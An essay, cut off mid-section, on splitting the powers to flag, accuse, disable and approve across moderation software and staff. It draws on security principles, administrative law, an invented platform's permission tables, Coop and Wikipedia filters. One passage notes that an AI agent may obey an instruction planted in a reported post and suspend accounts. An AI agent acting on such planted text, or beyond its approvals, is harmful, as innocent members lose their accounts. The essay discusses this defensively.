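# Separating the powers to flag, accuse, disable and approve in automated content moderation

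## The four powers and the reasons for dividing them

Content moderation is the work of enforcing an online service's rules on what people post and how they behave. It includes taking posts down, making them harder to find, and suspending or closing accounts. *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), an overview by the United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, reports that by late 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was making about 100 million enforcement attempts on content every day. No workforce can review that much, so software does most of the detection and much of the enforcement. Automated tools were the first to find 93.7% of the videos YouTube removed in early 2023.

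Some platforms promise not to punish an account until a person has decided to. The value of this promise depends on who holds the four powers to flag, accuse, disable and approve. If one program or employee holds all four, the promised decision may be only a formal approval of an outcome already settled. The security rule called separation of duties guards against this by forbidding any person or program to complete a sensitive action alone.

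### One image, from upload to appeal

Suppose a history teacher uploads a photograph of a Nazi rally for a lesson. A platform could remove it by mistake. Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a newsletter piece by Cory Doctorow, mentions history videos that platforms took down while trying to purge Holocaust denial. The stages below follow Ofcom's simplified account, which draws on talks with six services but doesn't match any real service exactly.

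Before the photograph appears, software checks it against databases of known prohibited material. The usual method is hash matching, in which a program computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files that people have already judged prohibited. Similarity matching also accepts near matches, so it can catch a cropped copy, but it sometimes catches a different picture. If the software finds a match, it blocks publication. The teacher's photograph matches nothing and goes up within seconds.

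Next, a classifier, which is a program trained on examples that people have labelled, estimates how likely a new item is to break a particular rule. The platform sets thresholds, which are scores that trigger an action. For example, it might send an image to a moderator at 0.80 and remove it immediately at 0.98. The photograph scores 0.91, so it would join the moderators' queue. If the platform lowers the first threshold, moderators will see more propaganda, but also more images used to teach history.

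The photograph may stay up while it waits, perhaps with less prominence. Meta orders its queue by how likely a violation is, how fast the item is spreading and how severe the harm would be, so a case that ranks low can wait a long time. Eventually a moderator, who sees the swastikas but not the lesson plan, removes the picture. The removal adds a third strike to the teacher's account. A strike is a recorded violation that counts towards a later penalty, and on this imaginary platform the third brings a suspension. She receives a notice saying that she has promoted extremism, and she can no longer log in.

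She appeals, and another moderator reads her explanation and restores the photograph and the account. The platform should also remove any strike from her record, because clearing a flag means deciding that it was unfounded, and that decision should undo everything the flag caused.

### What each power is

- To flag is to record that an item or account may break a rule and that somebody should look at it. A flag decides nothing.
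- To accuse is to state, to the user or to an outside body such as the police, that the user has committed a named violation.
- To disable is to take away a person's use of an account, for a time or for good.
- To approve is to authorise a proposed accusation or sanction after examining the case. The approver must also be able to refuse.

Usage of "flag" varies. Ofcom mostly keeps "flagging" for automated tools and calls a user's complaint a "report". *Cleaning Up the Streets* (Zhang, Montague and Jhaver, 2023), a study based on interviews with 25 users, calls the complaint a "flag". A broad sense that covers both is more useful here, because a machine's score and a user's complaint should have the same effect of prompting somebody to look at the content.

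The teacher's case combined the powers, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can be used separately. A moderator looks at a flagged holiday photograph, finds nothing wrong and clears it, and the owner never hears of it. Another approves the removal of a post that gives out a stranger's phone number, but refuses to penalise the author, who had copied the number from a public notice. A platform locks an account for a day after a sign-in from an unfamiliar country, which disables the account without accusing its owner of anything. A platform may also accuse a user without disabling the account, as when it reports a threat to the police but leaves the account open because they have asked it not to alert the suspect.

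A moderation system can impose a hold after a flag and before any sanction. A hold is a limited, reversible restriction, such as a pause on uploads, that lasts only while somebody reviews the flag.

### Leaks

A leak is any path that lets a component with one power produce the effect of another power it was not given. A component is anything that can act in the pipeline, including a classifier, a fixed rule, an AI agent, a reviewer, a support worker or an outside reporter.

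A strike system can easily give a classifier the power to suspend accounts, even if it has no permission to touch them. For example, a classifier may be allowed to remove posts automatically when they score above its upper threshold. Each removal adds a strike, and a separate rule suspends any account with three. If the classifier makes the same mistake about the same teacher three times in a week, the teacher's account is suspended without anyone having looked at it, even though every component has stayed within its written permissions.

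Powers that are separate on paper can also merge in more ordinary ways. A temporary hold becomes a ban in effect if the review queue is three months long. If a moderator has ten seconds per case and a target for agreeing with the software, the power to approve passes back to the software that proposed the case. A list of who may take each action is therefore a poor guide to who holds each power, and one also has to trace what happens after the action is taken.

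### Why not let one component do it all?

One reason is that mistakes in the four powers do different amounts of harm. A wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a moderator's time, as long as the flag decides nothing by itself. A wrong ban can make someone lose years of photographs or a business lose its customers. A wrong accusation can keep doing harm after it is corrected, especially if it has gone to the police. A wrong approval makes an existing mistake look as if a person has checked it, which gives the next person who opens the file a reason to trust it. So a classifier that is wrong half the time may be quite a good source of flags, if moderators have time to check them, but it would be far too unreliable to decide cases.

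The powers also require different evidence. Suspicion is enough for a flag, and flags can have little basis. Zhang and colleagues cite research on players who flagged teammates they blamed for a lost game, and on fans of Chinese celebrities who organised mass reports against critics. An accusation needs a particular rule and facts that fit it, including context that may lie outside the image. The decision to disable an account also depends on whether the owner or somebody who had stolen the password posted the image, and on whether the penalty suits the offence. An approver needs all of this information, plus any evidence against disabling the account, and a risk score supplies almost none of it.

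Dividing the powers also limits the damage from faults and corruption. Software has bugs, attackers trick staff, and employees sometimes take bribes or hold grudges. If one component can take a case from suspicion to punishment, any one of these is enough to get an innocent user punished. This is the oldest of the arguments, and engineers worked it out long before anyone moderated social media.

### The rule in computer security

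Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One is separation of privilege, which means using a lock that needs two keys where feasible, because it is more robust than a lock that needs one. If different people, programs or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with this observation in 1973, and give as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Another of the principles, least privilege, is to give every program and user only the permissions the job requires.

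Two smaller points in the paper fit moderation well. The first is an example of an airline that lets its reservation agents make and cancel bookings but not print the passenger list, so that a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. The airline thus withholds the power to speak to the authorities from staff who handle the same records all day. The second is the question of whether there is "any way that O'Hara could access file X". Answering it requires checking whether O'Hara has permission, whether he can change the permissions on the file, and whether he can change who may change them. Looking for leaks in a moderation system requires the same checks, applied to bans instead of files.

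Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat their principles as absolute. They wrote that a violation is a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design carefully. That approach seems right for moderation too, where some exceptions are defensible.

In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought bookkeepers' division of duties into computer security. Military security was mainly about keeping secrets. As the textbook account *Commercial Security* explains, they argued that businesses care more about keeping accurate records, and that one important safeguard is to stop any single person from carrying out certain functions, or sequences of functions, alone. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a three-day meeting that October to discuss the paper.

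The standard illustration is a payment, where one clerk prepares the voucher and another issues the cheque. A more flexible version lets the same clerk do both jobs, but never on the same voucher. A moderation team can copy this version directly by letting a moderator review cases on Monday and hear appeals on Tuesday, as long as none of the appeals concern decisions they made on Monday.

Separation of duties is now routine. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's current catalogue of security controls, lists it as AC-5. Under AC-5, an organisation must identify and document the duties that need separating, and define access permissions that support the split.

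### The rule in law, and Douek's version for platforms

Lawyers arrived at a similar rule for a different reason, which was to prevent bias. A US agency such as the Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company, bring a complaint against it and then decide whether the complaint was justified. Congress let such agencies keep all three powers, but section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from taking part or advising in the decision on that case or a factually related one. The court in *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (OpenJurist) quotes this section and says its purpose is to minimise the unfairness of one agency having so many responsibilities.

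The statute also bars the official who hears the evidence from working under the investigators' supervision. A platform whose reviewers report to the head of the detection team would fail that test, however many people signed off each ban. But investigators can still take part in the proceeding as witnesses or counsel under a federal housing regulation, eCFR's *Separation of functions*. Detection staff could likewise explain their evidence to a reviewer, on the record, without sitting in on the decision. None of this law binds private platforms, but they can use it as a model.

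The legal scholar Evelyn Douek did borrow from it, but to separate different functions. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that moderation at this scale should be seen as mass administration rather than as a court that applies speech rules to one post after another. She says the choices that matter most, how to design the tools and which errors to prefer, come before any individual case. Adding more rights of appeal, in her view, therefore produces "accountability theatre". Explaining the argument to Justin Hendrix on the podcast *The Sunday Show* (2022), she used "separation of functions" to mean a barrier between the people who enforce the rules and the teams responsible for growth or government lobbying. She cited reporting that such teams at Facebook had interfered in enforcement decisions.

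Douek's wall keeps outside interests away from the enforcers. It is separate from the older rule that an investigator may not judge, which stops enforcers from checking their own work. A sound design needs both, because a platform with only the wall could still let one enforcement team flag, accuse and ban, and a platform that only divided those powers could still let a lobbyist overrule the result.

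Her wider argument both supports and weakens the case for dividing powers. It supports the case because division is a structural decision made in advance, so it also affects people who never appeal. The people who do appeal are a skewed group. Douek told Hendrix that in one quarterly report by Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews some of the company's decisions, 20 users appealed the removal of their own posts for every one who wanted someone else's post removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at taking posts down than at leaving them up.

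She doubts that adding a human reviewer makes decisions more accurate, and asked to see data. This is a serious objection, because a second reviewer adds little if they approve everything. A platform can't infer from the principle of separation alone that reviewers catch mistakes, so it has to measure whether they do.

In a reply called *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick disputes the original paper's starting point, its account of earlier scholarship. Doctorow, writing in Pluralistic, found the original paper's critique "a lot crisper than the recommendations". The proposed wall does not depend on who is right about the earlier scholarship, and it is among the easier parts of the programme to build.

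### What separation costs

The most obvious drawback of dividing these powers is delay, which harms victims of abuse. Ofcom notes that if reported posts stay up until a moderator sees them, the platform wrongly removes fewer of them, but harmful ones remain visible longer and reach more people. Requiring a second person for account sanctions adds to the delay. A hold partly offsets this because it can stop new uploads within seconds while leaving the account and the user's reputation intact, but it does little about harm that has already spread.

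Review also harms the people who have to look at the material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, counts relief for badly paid moderators among the benefits of automation, though it argues that software should help moderators rather than replace them. If two people must open every file, a thousand cases mean two thousand viewings. Douek suggests that for child sexual abuse material, it may be right to tolerate some machine errors to spare the staff. That argument is strongest for removing files and much weaker for telling the police that a named person is a criminal, where a mistake does the most damage.

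Moderators also cost money, and Ofcom reports that services may see diminishing returns as they hire more. A large company can afford separate teams, but a forum with one volunteer administrator may have to settle for waiting a day before a permanent ban, or for having a moderator from another forum hear appeals.

The drawback that is easiest to miss is that no one may take responsibility. The engineer can say that a person approved the ban, and the reviewer can say that the system recommended it. Platforms have shifted blame before. Douek notes that when they relied on fact-checkers and, during the pandemic, on the World Health Organization, they could tell angry users to blame the authorities. Ari Waldman, who reviewed her draft for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, warned of "managerialism and performative theatre". Dividing a decision among five components makes both easier,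 unless one named person answers for each sanction.

### The case for banning spam accounts automatically

The case for skipping human review is strongest for spam. One person with a script can register accounts far faster than any team can review them, and delay exposes other users to more fraud or junk. Banning a throwaway account usually deprives nobody of anything they value. A reviewer would also add little, because the evidence lies in the pattern across thousands of accounts, any one of which may look ordinary.

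Platforms already work this way with spam posts. According to Pinterest figures quoted by Ofcom, fully automated tools made 99% of the platform's deactivations for spam in the last quarter of 2022, but 3% of those for self-harm and harmful behaviour. LinkedIn reported that automated defences stopped 99.3% of spam in the second half of that year. These figures cover content, not account bans, and they show how much companies rely on the tools rather than how often the tools are right.

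The Santa Clara Principles, a set of civil-society standards that EFF endorses, allow automated suspensions only with "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. High confidence for one category of content does not justify the same confidence for another. According to EFF, leaked documents showed that Meta's tools for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language material 77% of the time.

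So the exception for spam should be narrow. It fits a batch of day-old accounts that one script created, but not a ten-year-old account that suddenly posts forty links, since a thief may have taken it over and the owner will want it back. Even for the day-old batch, a platform should offer a quick way to restore accounts, because some real newcomers will look like spam. It should also watch who can apply the spam label, because if any classifier can apply it to any account, any account can be made to bypass approval.

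## Writing the permissions and enforcing them in software

As the spam label shows, a table of permissions has to cover labels and settings as well as staff. Designers therefore start by listing everything that can affect a case. They then list the states a case can be in and who may cause each change of state. Finally, they build software that blocks any other change.

The example used here is Pinhole, an invented photo-sharing service with two million members and ten reviewers on shift each day.

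### The components

Pinhole has a hash matcher, a classifier and a strike rule that counts violations. It also runs an AI agent that collects a member's recent posts and drafts a summary for the reviewer. Members and outside organisations send reports. Among the staff, reviewers decide cases, child-safety officers decide what goes to the authorities, appeal reviewers hear complaints, and support workers answer email.

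The programs that carry out decisions should check permissions too. At Pinhole, these are the account service, which locks members out, the notice service, which tells them why, and the reporting service, which sends reports to outside bodies. Checks are hardest to bypass in these programs. For example, every suspension has to go through the account service, even if it comes by a route that nobody thought of when writing the permissions.

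The list should also include staff who change settings. A manager who lowers the classifier's removal threshold from 0.98 to 0.90 may cause more removals in an afternoon than a reviewer does in a year, without ever opening a case. An administrator who assigns roles may be able to assign herself any of them.

### The states of a case

A case opens with a flag. Pinhole allows these changes of state and no others:

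| Change of state | Who may cause it | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| New case → flagged | Any member, outside reporter, detection program or employee with the power to flag | A reason, plus the score and version if a program raised the flag |
| Flagged → held | Hash matcher, classifier, reviewer or child-safety officer | An end time at most 48 hours away |
| Held → flagged | The clock, when the hold runs out | Nothing |
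| Flagged or held → under review | The reviewer who opens the case | A reviewer's name on the case |
| Under review → cleared | That reviewer | A written reason |
| Under review → approved | That reviewer, if someone else raised the flag | An approval record |
| Approved → accused | Notice service or reporting service | An approval for that statement |
| Approved → disabled | Account service | An approval for that sanction |
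| Accused or disabled → appealed | The member | Her request |
| Appealed → restored | An appeal reviewer who did not approve the sanction | A written reason |
| Appealed → accused or disabled, as before | An appeal reviewer who did not approve the sanction | A written reason that the member can read |

The table has no line leading directly from flagged or held to disabled. A programmer who wants one has to request it, and someone then has to justify adding it.

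A case can be held and under review at the same time, which causes bugs if the software stores only one state per case. Suppose a nightly job lifts expired holds by searching for cases marked "held". When a reviewer opens a held case, its state changes to "under review", so the job no longer finds it and the member's uploads stay paused until somebody notices. Pinhole avoids this by storing the hold separately, with its own end time.

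### Who holds which power

| Component | Flag | Hold | Approve | Accuse | Disable | Clear or restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member or outside reporter | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hash matcher | Yes | Up to 48 hours | No | No | No | No |
| Classifier | Yes | Up to 48 hours | No | No | No | No |
| Strike rule | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI agent | Yes | No | No | Drafts only | No | No |
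| Reviewer | Yes | Yes, and may renew | Notices to members and sanctions, if someone else raised the flag | No | No | Clears |
| Child-safety officer | Yes | Yes, and may renew | Outside reports only | No | No | No |
| Appeal reviewer | No | No | No | No | No | Restores, if someone else approved the sanction |
| Support worker | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Notice service | No | No | No | To the member, with an approval | No | No |
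| Reporting service | No | No | No | To outside bodies, with an approval | No | No |
| Account service | No | Carries out | No | No | With an approval | Carries out |
| Settings manager | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Role administrator | No | No | No | No | No | No |

No one can both approve a suspension and carry it out. Reviewers can't change an account directly, and the account service carries out only the suspensions they have approved. The strike rule can only flag, so a third strike sends the member's case to a reviewer instead of locking her out.

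The settings manager and the role administrator have "no" in every column, but they need the closest watching because they can change what a "yes" allows everyone else to do.

Pinhole makes one exception, for spam. The account service may close an account without approval if the account is less than 48 hours old and belongs to a batch that one script registered. The service looks up the registration date itself, so a wrong spam label can't cause it to close an older account.

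### Five rules

The tables are specific to Pinhole, but the rules behind them would suit most platforms:

1. Every disabling has an earlier approval by a person who did not raise the flag.
2. Every hold expires or is renewed by a person.
3. Clearing a case undoes every effect of the flag.
4. A report to an outside body needs its own approval.
5. Whoever hears the appeal did not approve the sanction.

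An auditor can test each of these against the platform's records. To test the first, for example, she would list every disabled account, set aside any closed under the written spam exception, and check that someone other than the flagger had approved each of the rest before it was disabled.

Clearing a case should reverse every effect of the flag, but a reviewer can easily miss some. Suppose the classifier flags a member's beach photograph. Pinhole pauses her uploads, hides the photograph from search, adds a strike, lowers her trust score and puts the photograph's hash on a block list. A reviewer clears the case but lifts only the pause, because that is what the member complained about. Three months later she reaches three strikes because the forgotten one still counts. To prevent this, Pinhole labels every effect with the number of the flag that caused it, and clearing the case reverses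 everything with that number. If Pinhole has already shared the hash with another platform, it can't reverse that, so it has to send a correction.

Reports to outside bodies need their own approval because the grounds for acting against a member on the platform may not justify a report. A reviewer may rightly suspend a member for a violent joke about a referee without believing that the police should be told. Where the law requires a platform to report something, the approver checks that the material is what the law describes.

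Some services already promise that a different person will hear the appeal. The open-source social network Mastodon does so in its help page *Moderation Decisions and Appeals*. The company behind the forum software Discourse assigns a different member of its moderation team, or a lawyer if no moderator is available, which is sensible for a small company. But TSPA's *User Appeals*, guidance from a professional association for people who do this work, explains that even a new person can repeat a mistake if the original process caused it and the appeal is designed to copy that process.

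### Static and dynamic separation

Static separation bars anyone from holding both of two roles. Dynamic separation lets a person hold both but not use both on the same case. For example, a clerk under dynamic separation may prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared.

Static separation is easy to check because the software only has to compare two lists of names, but it fails when people change jobs. Suppose Pinhole keeps its reviewers and appeal reviewers in separate teams. Mira approves a suspension on Monday, moves to the appeals team on Wednesday, and on Friday opens the appeal against her own decision. The software finds no problem because she has never held both roles at once. Static separation also wastes skills in a small team. If the only employee who reads Tamil is a reviewer, a Tamil speaker's appeal has to go to somebody who can't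 read the post.

Dynamic separation would stop Mira from opening the appeal, because the software would first check who approved the suspension. But it depends on what counts as the same case. Suppose Tom, a reviewer, flags a member's photograph, which opens case 501. Another reviewer removes the photograph, giving the member her third strike, so the strike rule opens case 502 about her whole account. The records for case 502 list the strike rule as the source of the flag, so Tom may approve a suspension that began with his own flag. The American statute on agency hearings addresses this problem by barring investigators from factually related cases too. Pinhole could likewise bar anyone whose flag contributed to the new case.

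Pinhole needs both types of separation. It should use static separation between changing settings and approving sanctions, because a dynamic check treats a detection rule as the flagger and would let the person who wrote the rule review what it flags. For reviews and appeals, dynamic separation is usually enough and lets a small team share the work.

In standards for role-based access control, "dynamic separation" can also have a weaker meaning, that nobody may activate both roles in the same login session. Tom could get around this rule by logging out and back in.

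Publishing software offers a partial model for the stronger version. djangocms-moderation's *Roles and permissions* documents a tool that sends web pages through review before publication. The tool distinguishes the author of each collection of pages from its reviewers, whatever permissions their accounts have. A moderation tool could similarly record who flagged and who approved each case, and block the case if they are the same person.

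### The approval record

To enforce these rules, Pinhole makes the account service refuse any request that lacks a valid approval record. The record covers one case, one action, one version of the evidence and a limited time. In this example, a reviewer called Daniel Osei has approved the suspension of a member for selling counterfeit handbags:

| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
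| Case | 48210, member 7731 | Using the approval against another member |
| Approver | Daniel Osei, reviewer | A suspension that nobody answers for |
| Action | Suspend for 7 days | Turning a short suspension into a permanent ban |
| Evidence | Version 3 of the case file | Punishing someone after the facts have changed |
| Expiry | 14 March, 18:00 | Acting on a forgotten approval months later |
| Use | Once | Punishing the member twice |

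When Osei approves the suspension, the review tool creates the record and signs it with a secret key, so that other programs can detect a forgery. The account service checks the signature, then checks that the account and action in the request match those in the record. It also checks whether the approval has expired or already been used. Finally, it looks up the current version of the evidence and who raised the flag, and refuses the request if the evidence has changed or if Osei raised the flag himself.

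Suppose Osei approves the suspension at 10:00, and at 11:30 the member sends receipts from an authorised dealer. A support worker adds them to the file, which becomes version 4. When the request reaches the account service at noon, the service refuses it because Osei approved an earlier version, and he has to review the file again. A dishonest seller could keep delaying a suspension by sending a new document every hour. Pinhole therefore accepts one reply before the decision and leaves anything later for the appeal.

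The single-use limit matters because computers often send the same instruction twice. *Setting Up Enforcement Actions*, by the moderation company Hive, tells customers to expect repeated triggers for the same user or post, because several rules matched or the system retried a failed action. If the account service added seven days for each message, three copies of one approved request would suspend the member for 21 days. The service should recognise the second and third copies and confirm only that the suspension is already in place.

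Software developers use a similar arrangement to protect important code. GitHub's *Permissions of custom organization roles* lists one permission to push changes to a protected branch, a guarded copy of the code, and a separate permission to bypass the branch's protection rules. Someone with only the first permission must still follow those rules. A moderation platform could treat emergency powers the same way, so that a senior employee's ordinary permissions don't include skipping approval.

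An approval record proves that Osei pressed the button while version 3 was on his screen, but not that he read it. It doesn't prove even that if the engineers who run the account service hold the signing key, because they could then forge approvals.

### Rules on paper, on screen and in a prompt

A platform could instead write "no suspension without human approval" in a policy document, and people do follow such rules. In 2014 the volunteers behind Wikipedia and its sister sites agreed that global filters, programs that check edits on many sites at once, should not block users on individual sites. Engineers later moved this rule into the software settings through a task on their public tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Set 'blockautopromote', 'block' and 'rangeblock' global AbuseFilter actions as locally disabled*. According to the task, no global filter was applying the forbidden actions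 at the time. But while the rule was only written down, one careless filter author could have broken it.

A rule can also exist only in the layout of a screen, when the designer hides a button but leaves the action available elsewhere. Coop, an open-source review tool from the non-profit ROOST, lets a platform hide chosen actions in a particular review queue. However, ROOST's *Coop User Guide* also describes an investigation tool in which staff can act on an item outside any queue. Hiding "delete account" in one queue keeps a moderator from choosing it there by mistake, but it shouldn't be the account's only protection.

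An instruction to wait for approval may not stop an AI agent whose credentials let it suspend accounts. The agent may misinterpret the instruction, or follow a contrary one that somebody has planted in a reported post. If the account service requires an approval record for each suspension, it refuses the agent's unapproved request and logs it.

### Separate roles under one controller

Suppose Pinhole has built all of this, and one team chooses the classifier's threshold, the answer preselected on the reviewer's screen, and the reviewers' targets. At a threshold of 0.80, the classifier flags 1,800 cases a day. Ten reviewers with six hours each for casework have 120 seconds per case. The team lowers the threshold to 0.60 to catch more violations, and the number of flags rises to 7,200 a day, which leaves the reviewers 30 seconds per case.

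The team has also preselected "violation", so confirming a flag takes one click, while clearing it takes three and a written reason. It expects reviewers to agree with the classifier 95% of the time. If 30% of the new flags are wrong, a reviewer who made no mistakes would agree only 70% of the time and miss the target. The permission table hasn't changed and every suspension has a valid approval from a person, but the team that controls the flags now largely controls the approvals too.

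Ofcom notes that providers must decide how many wrongful removals and missed violations to accept from automatic systems. A named person should be responsible for that decision, and that person shouldn't also run the review team. At Pinhole, a detection manager could set the thresholds and a review manager could set the screen defaults and targets, and each would have to agree to the other's changes. The two managers should also report to different people, because a shared boss would control both sets of decisions.

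Some commercial tools combine these powers by design. Unity's *User roles* describes the safety roles in the company's tools for game developers. A Safety Moderator can view sessions and act on players' reports. A Safety Admin can do both and also change project settings that may affect processing. Organisation members with the base role of owner or manager receive all the safety roles by default. This is convenient for a small studio, but a larger one would have to look for people who have the combined role only because of the default.

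### The roles in Coop

ROOST aims its tools at platforms of all sizes, as it explains in ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0*, so many small services may start with its choice of roles. ROOST's *Administration* lists seven:

| Role | Review cases | Make detection rules live | Act on content in bulk | See child-safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules Manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
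| Moderator Manager | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child Safety Moderator | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Moderator | Yes | No | No | No |
| External Moderator | Yes | No | No | No |
| Analyst | No | No | No | No |

The roles separate writing rules from reviewing cases quite well. A Rules Manager can't open the review console, and a Moderator Manager can't edit rules. Analysts can test "background" rules, which ROOST says record what they catch without triggering any action, but they can't make a rule live. The division is stricter than in an earlier version of the table, which listed analysts and rules managers in one row with access to every review queue.

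Coop has no separate power to approve, and an Admin can do everything. If a classifier flags an account and a moderator chooses to delete it, one person has made an independent decision, which satisfies the first of the five rules. A Rules Manager can delete accounts without a reviewer, through a live rule that deletes them automatically.

Strikes can also lead to a ban. ROOST's *Automated Routing & Enforcement* gives an example in which a serious violation might add 3 points to a user's score. At 5 points the user goes to manual review, at 10 she temporarily loses the ability to post, and at 20 Coop triggers a ban. Suppose a live rule wrongly removes seven of her posts, adding 3 points each time. The second removal takes her to 6 points and puts her in the review queue. The fourth takes her to 12 and stops her from posting, but the rule can still remove her older posts. If it removes three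 more before a reviewer reaches her case, she has 21 points and loses her account. A platform can fix this by changing the action at 20 points from a ban to an urgent review.

Coop sends each action, such as a ban, as a request to the platform's server, which carries it out. According to ROOST's *Handling Actions*, the request always identifies the item and the action, and it includes the email address of the Coop user who took the action unless a rule triggered it. A signature lets the server confirm that the request came from Coop, but a ban that no person has considered can also have a valid signature. The documented fields don't include a version of the evidence or an expiry time, and Coop may retry a failed delivery up to five times.

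Under this arrangement, the platform can easily add its own check because it writes the code that receives the request. That code could reject any ban request that lacks a person's email address. This would stop fully automatic bans, but a Rules Manager could still issue bans in bulk, because an email address shows only that somebody took the action. A stronger check would treat Coop's request as a proposal and wait for an approval record.

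Getting a second opinion inside Coop takes some extra work because, according to the earlier guide, Coop prevents two moderators from receiving the same job to avoid duplicate effort. ROOST's roadmap for the second half of 2026 lists role-based access control among its current work and puts secondary reviews in the next group of features, some of which depend on continued funding and a larger team.

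ROOST's *Appeals* shows how to send every appeal to a dedicated queue. Because moderators see only the queues they have permission to see, a platform can reserve that queue for people who don't make first decisions. But the message that reports the outcome to the platform has no field for the reviewer's name, so the platform can't use that message to check that a different person heard the appeal.

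Coop comes closest to following the rule about outside reports. A moderator who suspects child abuse can move a case to a queue for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for such reports. A reviewer with access to child-safety data then reviews all the user's media together and chooses the type of incident. The accusation is therefore examined separately, but a platform that wants two people involved should check that the same person can't do both steps.

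### Wikipedia's filters, bots and administrators

English Wikipedia doesn't let its edit filters block users, although the software has that feature. Aude (2009), in *Abuse Filter is enabled*, announced software that checks every edit against patterns of vandalism, and listed possible responses ranging from logging an edit to blocking its author. A May 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation* listed blocking as unavailable on the site, and a draft introduction on the edit filter talk page in June 2024 also described the feature as disabled.

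A filter can log an edit, tag it for review, warn the author or reject the edit. According to the documentation, it can also remove autoconfirmed status, which new accounts gain automatically and need to edit some protected pages. Removing that status goes beyond flagging because it restricts the account as well as the edit.

Under Wikipedia's blocking policy, any user may report disruption, but about 800 administrators decide whether to block or unblock. Bots, programs that edit through their own accounts, need the community's approval before they run. An ordinary bot can undo vandalism and report the vandal, but it can't block anyone. Bots that administrators run with administrator rights are an exception, so a list of components should name each one.

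Wikipedia is less strict about people. An administrator can notice a vandal, decide to block him and do it, all within a minute. Under the site's policies, administrators should stay out of disputes in which they are personally involved, but the software doesn't stop them. Wikipedia has chosen speed, and it relies on public records and on other administrators, who can reverse a block. That would be hard to copy on a commercial platform where nobody outside the company can see the case.

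Other Wikimedia sites have made different choices with the same software. Croatian Wikipedia asked for filters that could block registered accounts indefinitely, which took three lines of configuration, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable AbuseFilter "block" action on hrwiki* shows. Polish Wikipedia asked for two-hour blocks in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable abusefilter blocking ability in plwiki*. The volunteer who made the request thought two hours was long enough to stop a vandal and let people impose a longer block if necessary. The Polish version works much like a hold, whereas the Croatian version lets a filter disable an account with no person involved. English Wikiversity, a sister site for learning materials, followed in spring 2026 with Wikimedia Phabricator's *Enable the abuse filter block action on English Wikiversity*.

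The Polish request also shows a useful division between writing filters and giving them the power to block people. Filter editors there needed the right to use restricted actions, and the site's configuration also had to allow blocking. The volunteer had assumed that the right alone would be enough, and he had to ask an engineer to change the configuration.

This protection has had at least one gap. A bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator describes an English Wikipedia administrator who created a filter that stopped accounts from gaining autoconfirmed status, although the site's configuration didn't appear to allow it. A test on English Wikiversity, before that site enabled blocking, produced the same result. The software there did refuse to let the filter block anyone, so the setting prevented the most serious action but not a lesser one. The testers could not have learned this from the configuration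 and found it only by trying each action.

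## Flagging: what a machine's suspicion may trigger

Even when software prevents a filter from banning users, the filter may still take lesser actions against them on its own, so a platform has to decide which actions each source of flags may trigger. The mildest is sending the item to the review queue, and a hold is stronger. At most, a flag alone should remove the item, and its author should get no strike and keep the account.

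The choice depends on how often the source is wrong and on how much harm the item could do before a reviewer reaches it. A stranger's home address does most of its damage in the first few hours, while a photograph of counterfeit handbags can usually wait until the afternoon. Pinhole has settled on these limits:

| Source of the flag | Place in the queue | Hold of up to 48 hours | Removal without a penalty |
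|---|---|---|---|
| Member's report | Yes | No | No |
| Trusted flagger | Yes, near the front | No | No |
| Police | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier, score from 0.80 to 0.98 | Yes | No | No |
| Classifier, score above 0.98 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Match with a known child abuse image | Yes, at the front | Yes | Yes |
| Match with any other banned image | Yes | No | No |
| Strike rule | Yes | No | No |

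A removal adds a strike only after a reviewer has confirmed it, so unchecked mistakes never count towards a member's total.

### Why an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags

Consider a service much larger than Pinhole, which receives 10 million uploads a day. Of these, 100 break its rule against selling guns. Its classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everything else, which sounds excellent. Each day it produces:

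- True flags: 95% of 100 = 95
- False flags: 0.01% of 9,999,900 = about 1,000

Precision, the share of flagged items that broke the rule, is 95 ÷ 1,095, or just under 9%, so about ten in eleven flags are wrong. Because innocent uploads outnumber violations by 100,000 to one, even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false flags than correct ones.

This is a good result for a review queue. At two minutes a case, about six reviewers can check all 1,095 flags in a day (36.5 hours of work) and find 95 gun sellers among ten million uploads. If each flag disabled an account instead, the service would lock out about 1,000 innocent people a day.

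Precision therefore depends on how common violations are, as well as on the classifier. In January 2026 Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, published the results of a three-week trial of a spam model. The model would have flagged 468 of the 731 spam posts the site received, along with 31 posts that the company's records counted as legitimate, so 94% of its flags were right. One user counted 8,262 legitimate posts in the same period, which means the model would have wrongly flagged nearly 0.4% of them. That rate is almost forty times the gun classifier's, but the model's precision is ten times higher because about one post in twelve was spam. With 100 violations in 10 million uploads a day, the same model would produce 64 true flags and about 37,500 false ones daily. A platform that buys a classifier should ask for its error rates and calculate the precision for its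 own traffic.

### Raising the threshold or requiring several matches

The service can reduce false flags by acting only on higher scores. The figures below are invented, but real classifiers involve the same trade-off:

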